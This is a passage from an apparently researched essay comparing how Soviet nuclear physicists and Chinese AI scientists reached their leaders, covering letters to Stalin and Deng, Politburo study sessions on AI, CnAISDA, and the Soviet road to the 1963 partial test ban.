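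Kapitsa's letters to Khrushchev were mostly about how the state managed science. In his memoirs, a rare account from the leader's side, Khrushchev recalled asking Kapitsa to take up military research. Kapitsa declined, explaining that scientists, like artists, want people to see and discuss their work, which secrecy prevents. Khrushchev also refused to let him travel abroad, and later regretted it.

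### The weapons programme, the Academy and the party's staff

Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, had less need to write letters. On the evening of 25 January 1946 he met Stalin in the Kremlin, with Molotov and Beria present. According to Kurchatov's notes, Stalin told him to work broadly, on a Russian scale, and not to look for cheaper ways to build the bomb. Stalin also said that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and invited Kurchatov to ask for whatever he needed. The government raised scientists' pay sharply in March.

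Two months earlier, Kapitsa had recommended the cheaper approach to Stalin. Kapitsa criticised the plan and lost his position, whereas Kurchatov got everything he asked for after accepting it. Stalin had heard from both men, so access alone does not explain why they fared differently.

From 1953, Soviet weapons scientists worked under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. A designer with doubts about policy had to go through the minister, whose job was to produce warheads, or go around him. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, went around him when he appealed to Khrushchev against nuclear tests.

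The Academy's leaders were a step further from the party leadership. The Academy's president could write to the party's Central Committee and usually knew the party leader personally, but he also passed the party's instructions down to the scientists. In October 1955 some 300 scientists signed a petition against Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose rejection of genetics had party support and had wrecked Soviet biology. By later accounts, Kurchatov and the Academy's president, Alexander Nesmeyanov, raised the petition with Khrushchev, who called it outrageous. Lysenko still lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, but he regained it in 1961 and kept his power until Khrushchev fell in 1964. The Academy could get an unwelcome message to the party leader, but it could not secure a lasting change while he disagreed.

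Scientists with foreign contacts also dealt with the Central Committee's International Department, which handled relations with foreign communist parties and peace movements. The department had a say in who went to conferences such as Pugwash and received reports from those who came back. One reader of these reports, Anatoly Chernyaev, had worked there since 1961 and became Gorbachev's foreign policy aide in 1986, though by then Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev directly.

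### Lectures to the Politburo

China's leaders hear from experts at regular Politburo study sessions. Gore (2021), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, counted 144 sessions from 2002 to October 2020, on subjects from banking to philosophy. After an expert's lecture, Politburo members discuss the subject and the general secretary gives a speech. State media then report his speech but almost nothing of the lecture.

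Gao Wen gave the first lecture on AI on 31 October 2018. According to the official account, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi spoke mainly about economic growth and mastering core technologies. In one passage, he called for analyzing and preventing potential risks, and for AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable".

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the second lecture to the Politburo, on 25 April 2025, though people sometimes assume it was Yao or another Tsinghua signatory. Both the official account and People's Daily Online's list of sessions, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, name Zheng. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by an American research centre, records that he made suggestions for work but does not list them. Xi then warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring,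 early warning and emergency response, but he spent much more of his speech on chips, software, data and industry.

The way officials prepare the sessions makes it doubtful that the general secretary was responding to a scientist's warning about the danger. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, describes party officials choosing an expert and working on the lecture with him until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said preparation took more than three months. There can be three dress rehearsals. In the contributor's view, the sessions mostly announce and settle what the leader already thinks, and organisers choose a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects.

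The choice of lecturer may still reveal something about officials' interest in AI's risks. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with its risks. The ChinaTalk contributor found it encouraging that both AI lecturers had warned of danger. Zheng's warnings could have influenced his selection, but Gao's paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence came out three years after his 2018 lecture, so it cannot be why officials picked him.

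The lectures also have influence afterwards, because ministries quote them. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted the account of a session held two years earlier. If a scientist gets a sentence into the leader's speech, it can therefore spread widely through the bureaucracy.

Xue Lan has also lectured the Politburo, three times according to the same contributor, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. So at least one signatory of the IDAIS statements has addressed China's top leaders in person, though not about AI. Xi's 2025 remarks on early warning and emergency response may draw on emergency management, but there is no evidence that they came from Xue.

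In January 2026, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) lectured on "future industries", or what China should build next. His academy tests AI models and belongs to CnAISDA.

Judging by state media reports, professors lecture the Politburo on civilian AI, but its lecturers on defence and weapons come from the armed forces. People's Daily Online lists a researcher from the Academy of Military Sciences in July 2023 and an officer of the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department in July 2024. Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026) reports that an official from the commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture in July 2026. Xi told that meeting to strengthen the military use of unmanned and intelligent technology.

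Local party leaders hold similar sessions. In August 2026 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, lectured Shanghai's leadership, whose party secretary, Chen Jining, also sits on the Politburo. Zhou is among the Chinese scientists who worry most openly that safety research is falling behind. He was assigned to speak on how to study and carry out Xi's statements on AI. According to Yicai's *陈吉宁：强化基础研究和关键核心技术突破，加大人工智能基础理论攻关* (2026), Chen responded with a long list of plans for models, factories, data and talent. Towards the end he called for work on safety technology, graded regulation and standards for testing models. Zhou may have influenced that passage, but his views were also close to what Beijing had already approved.

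### Yao's letter and Xue's committees

In June 2024 Andrew Yao wrote to Xi about his twenty years of teaching in China. In his reply, which state media published, Xi praised Yao's work and encouraged him to keep training talented people, work across disciplines and help China become self-reliant in science. Xi did not mention AI risk, although Yao had helped convene the Beijing dialogue on that subject three months earlier.

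Singer and colleagues rightly list the letter among the signs of Yao's standing, since a Chinese scientist whom the general secretary has publicly praised is harder for officials to ignore or attack. Three weeks later, at a major conference in Shanghai, Yao evidently felt free to say that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and would be eliminated if they did nothing. But his exchange of letters with Xi was about education, so it is not evidence that he has advised Xi on AI safety, unless his own letter contained a warning that state media left out.

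Xue's main route to the leadership is slower. Sheehan observes that professors tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while in the United States company executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published a set of ethical norms in September 2021. One norm was to ensure that AI is always under human control. In October 2023 Xi introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which contained nearly the same words.

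This is the clearest path from one of the five to an official text. Xue chaired a named committee, its document is dated, and the leader's text came later. But this does not prove that the committee was the source. Xi had called for "controllable" AI in 2018, and Fu Ying had included controllability in her principles in 2019, both before the committee published anything. The committee may have made an existing idea more exact. Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, but there is no public record of what he has told the cabinet about AI or what it answered.

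Xue was also lead author of a 2024 report that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country and that governments should pay for together. A year later, Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good". The wording is similar enough that Xi may have borrowed it, but he did not apply it to safety. The ChinaTalk contributor points out that he was talking about the benefits of spreading AI, especially to poorer countries.

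Gao sits on at least two such bodies. He belongs to the government's strategic advisory committee, formed in 2018 to help carry out the national AI plan, and CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* lists him as deputy chief of the Ministry of Education's expert group on AI. He may also have a connection to the armed forces that the Tsinghua group lacks. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, judged that Pengcheng Laboratory, which he directs, had close links to the Chinese military and was therefore a less suitable partner for foreign institutes. There is no public evidence that he has used those links to urge caution.

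Some Chinese scientists become officials. Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher, was a vice minister of science when he led China's delegation to the British AI summit in 2023. Asia Society identifies Huang Ru, an academician in microelectronics, as a vice chair of the planning commission. Liu Guozhi, another academician, ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission from 2016 to 2021. He had better access to military decisions than any of the AI safety advocates, but in March 2026, during a purge of the armed forces, his name disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members.

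Zhang Ya-Qin has no documented direct route to China's leaders, such as a published letter, a Politburo lecture or a seat on a top advisory committee. His best-documented advisory post on AI risk is senior adviser to an international scientific report that the British government commissioned. As a convener of IDAIS, he probably met some of the unnamed officials to whom the scientists presented their statements. The only evidence that China's government drew on those statements is his own claim.

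### Internal reports

Much of the advice in China reaches officials through *neican*, internal reports that universities, think tanks and news agencies write for them. A leader who finds a report useful may write an instruction in the margin, which researchers treat as a professional success. Outsiders usually learn of a report only if its author or an official later talks about it, so successful reports are more likely to become known.

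In a famous example from outside AI, the scholars Wang Shaoguang and Hu Angang warned in 1993 that the central government was collecting too small a share of the country's taxes and losing control over the provinces. An internal version of their report circulated among senior officials, and in 1994 Beijing overhauled the tax system in the centre's favour. Many people credit the report for the change, although finance officials had already been preparing a reform.

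No internal report on AI risk by Yao, Xue or Zhang is public, though they may have written several. This is the most serious gap in the Chinese record, because scientists would be most likely to disagree with the leadership in private warnings. Their public remarks are a poor substitute. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable freedom while top-level policy is unsettled, but that sensible ones avoid contradicting party guidelines. It also finds that many of their warnings were given in Chinese to audiences in China and not promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant mainly to impress foreigners. Such talks could reach leaders indirectly by changing what officials and the public think, but nobody can trace a decision back to a speech.

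### CnAISDA

CnAISDA, a network with no laboratory of its own, gives several of these people a shared platform. Its members include Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and also does testing and technology-transfer work for the military industry. Its membership surprised Singer and colleagues, who thought the center might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among so many safety specialists.

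Tsinghua is the centre of the network. When Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA in 2025, its telephone number and address were at the university, and they found no separate staff, research team or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, which suits a body that mainly talks to foreigners better than one that hopes to advise Chinese ministries.

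The network's tie to the government is unclear. Fu Ying, who presented the network in Paris and in a newspaper article, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not tell which department provided the support, though they suggested the planning commission as one possibility. The network would have a route to the leadership if it reported to a powerful commission, but not if officials merely allowed it to attend conferences.

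CnAISDA leaves model testing to some of its members. They test for risks ranging from material that harms China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. One member, CAICT, can send its results straight to the industry ministry that oversees it, without going through CnAISDA. The network therefore has little to tell a leader that he could not hear from its members.

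CnAISDA probably matters to Yao, Xue and Fu because it gives them standing as China's recognised voices on the subject. Singer and colleagues expected its real effect to come through its members and their greater political capital. This prediction is plausible, but neither they nor Asia Society identify a decision by the top leadership that CnAISDA changed.

### Company founders

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reached the leaders much faster than any of the AI safety advocates. On 20 January 2025 his company released R1, a model that alarmed American competitors and shook stock markets. He spoke the same day at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on the government's annual report. On 17 February he attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs. Liang was not among the six business leaders whom state media named as speakers there, so his attendance shows that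 he had Xi's attention but not that he gave any advice.

Liang's success may have prompted the scientists' lecture. The ChinaTalk contributor notes that these sessions usually take a few months to prepare, so the April 2025 date would fit if officials began organising the session in January, after DeepSeek's breakthrough. This is a guess based on timing, but if it is correct, Liang's company put AI on the Politburo's agenda before a professor came to explain it.

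Foreign executives also have access. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, discussed AI development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which is chaired by Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding welcomed the board's support for a new international AI organisation and that the visitors expressed their commitment to the Chinese market. It does not mention either side discussing a limit on AI.

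Sheehan is right that professors have a larger role than founders in China's formal policy advice. But founders can be useful to the leadership without sitting on a committee, because they offer products, jobs and export sales. When a company has just given the leader something to celebrate, professors may not have his attention.

### Asking to build and asking to hold back

Two famous letters suggest that leaders respond more readily when scientists ask for a new programme than when they ask for restraint. Georgy Flyorov, a young nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, wrote the first. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. He had already written to the official who handled science for the State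 Defence Committee, the small group that ran the war, and sent several telegrams, but had received no answer. In April he wrote to Stalin and asked for a meeting of the country's leading physicists.

In September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume research on uranium. Intelligence from Britain explains the order at least as well as Flyorov's letter to Stalin, which popular histories often treat as the start of the Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had obtained a secret British study of the bomb in 1941, and Beria's staff had drafted a report on it for Stalin by the spring of 1942. There is no known reply to Flyorov, and it is uncertain whether Stalin read his letter.

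The Chinese letter is much better documented. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. They argued that China had to keep up with foreign work in advanced technology. The United States was then planning space-based missile defences, and Western Europe had started a joint research programme. By most accounts Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, delivered the letter. On 5 March Deng wrote on it that the matter had to be decided without delay.

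More than 200 experts then worked on a plan, which the party and the government approved in November. They named it the 863 programme, after the year and month of the letter. It paid for research in fields including biotechnology, space, lasers, automation and information technology. Zheng Nanning, who lectured Xi on AI, had been one of the programme's chief scientists, so the earlier generation's letter helped to make his career.

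The speed of a leader's reply reveals little about scientists' influence. Deng replied in two days, while appeals for restraint went unanswered for years, but leaders have also rejected scientists quickly. Stalin removed Kapitsa from the bomb project in less than four weeks, and Khrushchev took only hours to turn down one of Sakharov's appeals against testing. It makes more sense to compare what the leaders decided.

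The decisions do favour building, but the sample is badly skewed because people remember the letters that founded great programmes and forget the many that were ignored. In October 1940, for example, two physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, proposed a uranium bomb to the Soviet defence authorities, who did not take it up. Flyorov's own first letters got no answer either. A scientist who wanted to build also needed good timing, and it helped if spies or foreign rivals had already made the leader nervous.

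Chinese AI scientists cannot yet be compared with the Soviet academicians on this point, because there is no known letter in which one of them asked Xi to slow AI down. Their public requests were addressed to the whole world. Huang Tiejun signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. That October, Yao and Xue joined Western scientists in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In state media's report of his remarks to the Politburo eighteen months later, Xi discussed research funding at length but did not mention setting aside a share for safety.

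Scientists probably find it harder to win restraint from a leader than a new programme, even if the leader reads every letter they send. A new programme gives ministries money and staff, so they have reasons to support it. Restraint requires the same ministries to give something up, and the leader has to trust a scientist's claim that rivals will not take advantage.

### The evidence for each person

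| Person | Route | Evidence | Known result | Does it rest on the adviser's own word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Letters to Stalin and Khrushchev | The letters, Stalin's reply of 1946, Khrushchev's memoirs | Police freed Fock and Landau. Stalin released Kapitsa from the bomb project and later dismissed him | No, except for the story that Stalin protected him, which is hearsay |
| Igor Kurchatov | Weapons programme, meeting with Stalin in 1946 | Kurchatov's notes | More resources and better pay | Yes, for what Stalin said |
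| Georgy Flyorov | Letter to Stalin, 1942 | The letter | Uranium research resumed five months later, but intelligence may explain it | No |
| Wang Daheng and three colleagues | Letter to Deng, 1986 | Deng's written comment | The 863 programme | No |
| Gao Wen | Politburo lecture, 2018, and advisory bodies | Official account and committee lists | None traceable to him | No |
| Zheng Nanning | Politburo lecture, 2025 | Official account | Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks, but the lecture is secret | No |
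| Xue Lan | Expert committee, State Council post, Politburo lectures on other subjects | Committee document of 2021. ChinaTalk for the number of lectures | Xi's 2023 initiative repeated the call for human control | No |
| Andrew Yao | Letter to Xi, 2024 | Xi's published reply | Praise and encouragement, with no mention of AI risk | No |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | No direct route documented | His remark that governments used IDAIS statements | None confirmed | Yes |
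| Fu Ying | CnAISDA | Her article on its launch | A platform for talks abroad | Partly, for the government's support |
| Liang Wenfeng | Meetings with Li Qiang and Xi, 2025 | State media | No known request or reply | No |

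## Soviet physicists and the decisions on nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

At least four times between 1954 and 1962, Soviet weapons scientists warned their leaders about nuclear war or asked them to hold back nuclear tests. The leaders turned them down each time. In August 1963 the same government signed a treaty that ended its tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and some of these scientists claimed part of the credit.

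### The 1954 paper

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands with the force of 15 million tons (15 megatons) of TNT, three times what scientists had predicted. Radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the end of the month Igor Kurchatov and three other leaders of the Soviet atomic project had drafted an article about what such weapons could do. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe it in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). The four wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would be enough to end life on Earth, and they called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Party doctrine held that socialism would win any future war, so they were in effect telling the leaders it was wrong.

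They put this warning in an attack on President Dwight Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal that the nuclear powers pool some of their fissile material for peaceful use. The physicists argued that a power station could also make enough plutonium each year for dozens of bombs. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, helped with the draft and sent it on 1 April to the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with copies to the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. He proposed that four famous academicians from outside the weapons programme sign it in place of the real authors.

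Khrushchev or Molotov, or both, apparently stopped the article's publication. But in his formal reply to Washington that spring, Molotov used the half of the article that suited Soviet diplomacy, the physicists' arguments against Eisenhower's plan.

Malenkov had already gone further in public. In a speech on 12 March he warned that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization", as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb* recounts. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov may have told him what the physicists were going to write. This is possible, but the physicists had not finished their draft when he spoke, because it mentions two American explosions and the second took place on 27 March. News of the evacuations after the first explosion had broken the day before his speech, and he could have reached his conclusion from that.

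Malenkov's rivals made him retract the statement in April. At a party meeting in January 1955, Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if a war would kill everybody, and said it would be better to hand out coffins. Malenkov lost his post the next month.

Khrushchev then came round to the view he had just punished someone for expressing. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, his defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he personally favoured getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warning had influenced the leadership. They may be right, though Smirnov was a weapons physicist at Kurchatov's old institute and had reason to think well of Kurchatov. Zhukov had also supervised a 1954 army exercise in which an atomic bomb exploded, so he probably knew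 its effects without the physicists' warning.

The 1954 paper therefore reached the leaders, and they adopted its main point about two years later, though perhaps for other reasons. They did not give up any weapons, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of a new and much more powerful design.

At dinner that evening, Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, proposed a toast to the hope that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with a dirty joke. Sakharov took it to mean that scientists should make the bombs and let others decide how to use them.

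### Fallout and the halt of March 1958

Sakharov had become a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and was the most inventive of the bomb designers. In 1957 Kurchatov asked him to write about the American "clean bomb", which would leave less radioactive debris. Sakharov took this propaganda assignment seriously and did the calculations.

Neutrons from any hydrogen bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which remains in the air and in food for thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that no dose of radiation is too small to do harm. On that assumption, a tiny extra dose to each of several billion people kills some of them, although nobody can identify which. He calculated that a clean one-megaton bomb would cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. For tests in general, he estimated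 up to 10,000 deaths per megaton, so tests totaling 50 megatons might kill half a million people.

Kurchatov discussed the articles with Khrushchev twice, and Khrushchev approved them in June 1958. The state printed the popular version in magazines for foreign readers but not for Soviet ones. It was useful to Khrushchev, who had announced on 31 March that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Khrushchev gave up little by halting and made Washington look reckless.

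Smirnov and Zubok suggest that physicists' concerns may also have influenced the announcement, but they offer no document showing this. They do establish that Khrushchev was willing to spread a scientist's moral argument when it embarrassed his opponents. The articles did little to embarrass them, however. The scholarly version got almost no public attention in the West, although the journal was available in English, according to an introduction to its 1990 reprint (Sakharov 1990).

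### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the spring of 1958 Eisenhower, Khrushchev and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed to let scientists examine whether anyone could police a test ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and, according to the National Security Archive, studied four main ways to detect a distant explosion: sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up electromagnetic signals.

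Evgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet group. By 21 August the two sides had agreed on a design for a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They believed it could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of some unidentified tremors. The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop American tests for a year once talks began. Khrushchev accepted the experts' report as a basis for the talks, although it meant putting monitoring stations on Soviet soil.

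Of scientists' work on testing in the 1950s, this conference is the most likely to have helped produce binding restraint. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in early November 1958, and the Soviet Union did not resume until September 1961. But the leaders had agreed to hold the conference before the scientists agreed on anything, and the Soviet experts were official delegates with instructions.

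The scientists' agreement did not last. In January 1959 American negotiators brought new data from underground tests, which suggested that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American opponents of a ban then argued that the Soviets could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavern. Soviet and Western experts met again at the end of 1959 to discuss the problem, but they could not agree and issued separate statements. Haas's theory predicts that experts will settle such disputes by measurement, but here the measurements were new and the governments had positions to defend.

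### Kurchatov's appeal to Khrushchev

The Americans and British kept testing while the experts met in Geneva, and Khrushchev ordered Soviet scientists to prepare to resume tests. Sakharov thought resuming would destroy any trust in Soviet promises. In September 1958, by his own account, he went to see Kurchatov, the one official in the ministry who might sympathise and whom Khrushchev might listen to.

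Sakharov brought five proposals, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces from his memoirs. He proposed that the Soviet Union not test within a year of Khrushchev's announcement, that designers rework the new devices so that the armed forces could deploy them without a test, and that the ministry drop its rule that every device needed one. He also proposed that the state invest in computers and in laboratory experiments that could replace full explosions. A presentation in the same document matches these ideas to parts of the current US programme for maintaining warheads without explosive tests. Sakharov's proposals fell well short of disarmament, since they offered Khrushchev a way to keep improving his arsenal.

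Kurchatov agreed with most of Sakharov's argument. Although ill, he flew to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday, and presented it to him in person. Khrushchev refused. Sakharov later heard secondhand that Khrushchev was very displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died in February 1960. Sakharov admitted that he did not know what the two men had said to each other.

Sakharov's dates are also a little off. He remembered the new tests coming a couple of months after his talk with Kurchatov, but *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a chapter of an online biography on sakharov.space, says Soviet tests resumed on 30 September. Either the meeting was earlier than he thought or the interval was shorter. Kurchatov had the best access of any Soviet scientist and used it to ask for a delay, but the government adopted none of the proposals in time to affect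 the autumn tests.

### Sakharov's note and the test he could not stop

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would soon resume. He was not asking for their opinion. During the meeting Sakharov passed him a short note arguing that new tests would help the Americans catch up, and asking whether testing would do irreparable harm to the test ban talks and to peace.

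Khrushchev answered Sakharov's note at the dinner afterwards, speaking in front of everyone for at least half an hour. He said that Sakharov was a good scientist who was poking his nose into politics, and that he, Khrushchev, would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. Sakharov clearly had access to the leader, who read his note within hours and rejected it in detail.

Sakharov then went back to work and, by his own account, went all out. On 30 October his group's device exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya with a force of at least 50 megatons, still the largest man-made explosion. If Sakharov influenced policy in 1961, he did it through the design of the bomb, which could have produced twice that force. According to the biography on sakharov.space, he decided to halve it to limit the fallout. Khrushchev gave the party congress a different reason, that a full test might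 break windows in his own country. Viktor Adamsky and Smirnov, who both worked on the bomb, wrote in the Wilson Center bulletin that 97 per cent of the bomb's energy came from fusion, so it left relatively little debris for its size.

A year later Sakharov tried to prevent a test that he considered useless even in military terms. Two rival laboratories, his own at Arzamas-16 and a newer one in the Urals, had designed warheads of nearly the same power. Sakharov told Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, that testing both would add nothing to the country's defences. Slavsky would not listen, so Sakharov proposed to Evgeny Zababakhin, the head of the Urals laboratory, that Zababakhin test his device first. If it worked, Sakharov's laboratory would give up its own test.

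Zababakhin's device worked as planned on 25 September 1962, but it was somewhat heavier than the one from Arzamas-16, and the ministry scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, who was travelling in Central Asia, and begged him to intervene. Slavsky brought the test forward by several hours so that nobody could stop it. The second device exploded on 27 September with a yield of more than ten megatons. Sakharov, who estimated that the test would cause about 100,000 deaths for no military gain, put his head on his desk and wept.

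Khrushchev admired Sakharov. In March 1962 he embraced him while pinning on his third gold star as a Hero of Socialist Labour, and in his memoirs he called him a "crystal of morality" among Soviet scientists. But he thought that scientists should not make policy, and his successors took that attitude much further when they exiled Sakharov.

### From Pugwash to the Soviet negotiating position

The authorities did not let Sakharov take part in Pugwash because of the secrets he knew. The Soviet scientists who did go were less involved in making bombs and could talk more freely about detecting them. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three Americans and three Russians proposed a way around the dispute over monitoring stations.

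The quarrel was over foreign staff. The 1958 network needed them to live at stations inside the Soviet Union, but Soviet officials considered them spies. The six scientists suggested sealed seismographs that would run unattended in earthquake zones. International staff would collect the recordings, and the seal would show whether the host country had tampered with the machine. Newspapers called these machines "black boxes".

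Governments responded to the idea quickly. In November Macmillan told the House of Commons that the proposal had limitations but deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962). By 19 December the Soviet Union had proposed three black boxes on its own territory. A British minister replied that such stations could help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy about the automatic stations on 19 December. In January he agreed to move two of them to places Kennedy preferred, according to an editor's note to Kennedy's published letter.

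Few Soviet proposals can be traced so clearly and directly from scientists to a leader. The proposal described a specific device, its Soviet authors had direct contact with the Academy and the party, and the government adopted the idea within about three months. But the idea was not entirely new, since an American government panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959. The party also decided which scientists went to Pugwash, and it could have used them to try out a proposal that officials were already considering. Historians cannot rule this out without the instructions that the Soviet delegates carried to London.

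Even the participants argued about how to describe the scheme. When Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, answered a letter by Bertrand Russell on the subject in the *New York Times*, Joseph Rotblat wrote to the paper to explain what had happened. *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*, the Russell Archives' catalogue entry for Rotblat's letter, quotes him as promising to follow the agreed procedure on public comments about the conferences. The privacy of the conferences is one reason nobody can settle where the idea came from.

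### The dispute over inspections

The two governments also had to agree how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev's December letter offered two or three visits, in the belief that he was accepting an American figure. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had talked to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York that autumn. According to Khrushchev's letter, Dean had said that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten.

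Scientists probably added to the confusion. By later American accounts, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who knew the Russians from Pugwash, discussed the number of annual on-site inspections with Fedorov in the autumn of 1962. Wiesner suggested that Moscow open with an offer of three or four, so that Kennedy could ask for more and the two leaders could compromise. Khrushchev seems to have been told instead that three would be enough.

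The story is based on Americans' memories, and it does not fully explain Khrushchev's figure. Soviet negotiators had offered three inspections a year in July 1960 and withdrew the offer in 1961. So Khrushchev may have returned to the earlier number and been glad to hear that the Americans would now accept it.

American officials based the number of inspections they sought on how many tremors their instruments could not identify, while Moscow saw each inspection as a political concession to people who might be spies. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American account, describes Kuznetsov rejecting any scientific basis for a quota and reading out, in English, Khrushchev's limit of two or three stations and two or three inspections.

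The gap then narrowed but never closed. Washington wanted 20 inspections a year in 1960 but had come down to seven by the spring of 1963. The Federation of American Scientists reported hints that it might go lower if the other means of checking were reliable enough. In the British parliament, a member named Henderson suggested nine or ten automatic stations in return for fewer inspections, according to Hansard's *nuclear tests*. Kennedy also had to think about the Senate, where opponents of a ban already considered seven too few.

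In April 1963 Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who organised unofficial talks with the Russians, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections by assuring them that the Americans would agree. When the United States asked for eight, he looked foolish to his colleagues, and he told Cousins that it would not happen again.

Scientists at an informal meeting can explore an idea because they do not speak for anyone else. This worked well for the black boxes, which officials could examine on their merits, but badly for a number, which is useful only if a government will stand by it.

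### A ban without inspectors

The solution was to exclude underground tests from the ban. Wind carries debris from an explosion in the air across borders, so other countries can detect the test from their own territory. Tests under water and in space were also easier to detect from a distance than tests underground. A ban covering only tests in the air, under water and in space therefore needed no inspectors or "black boxes" (sealed, automatic seismic stations).

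Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that both sides had exaggerated fears about underground tests. American opponents of a ban claimed that testing in a cavern could make an explosion look 300 times weaker. The three physicists call Soviet leaders "paranoid" about the large number of inspections that Washington demanded. A partial ban avoided both problems by allowing underground tests. It also suited the weapons laboratories, which could continue their work, and this helped Kennedy win the Senate's consent.

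The idea of a partial test ban came from the West. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev turned it down. Kennedy and Macmillan made a similar offer in September 1961, and in August 1962 their negotiators in Geneva presented a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Moscow rejected it. The question about the Soviet scientists is therefore whether they helped change Khrushchev's mind about an offer he had already rejected.

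Adamsky, Sakharov's colleague at Arzamas-16, believed that physicists influenced Khrushchev's decision to accept a partial test ban. He wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev recommending a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and later described the episode in an essay, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*. Sakharov liked the idea at once and used his connections to get it to the leadership. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept such a ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and had a text ten days later, and their ministers signed it on 5 August.

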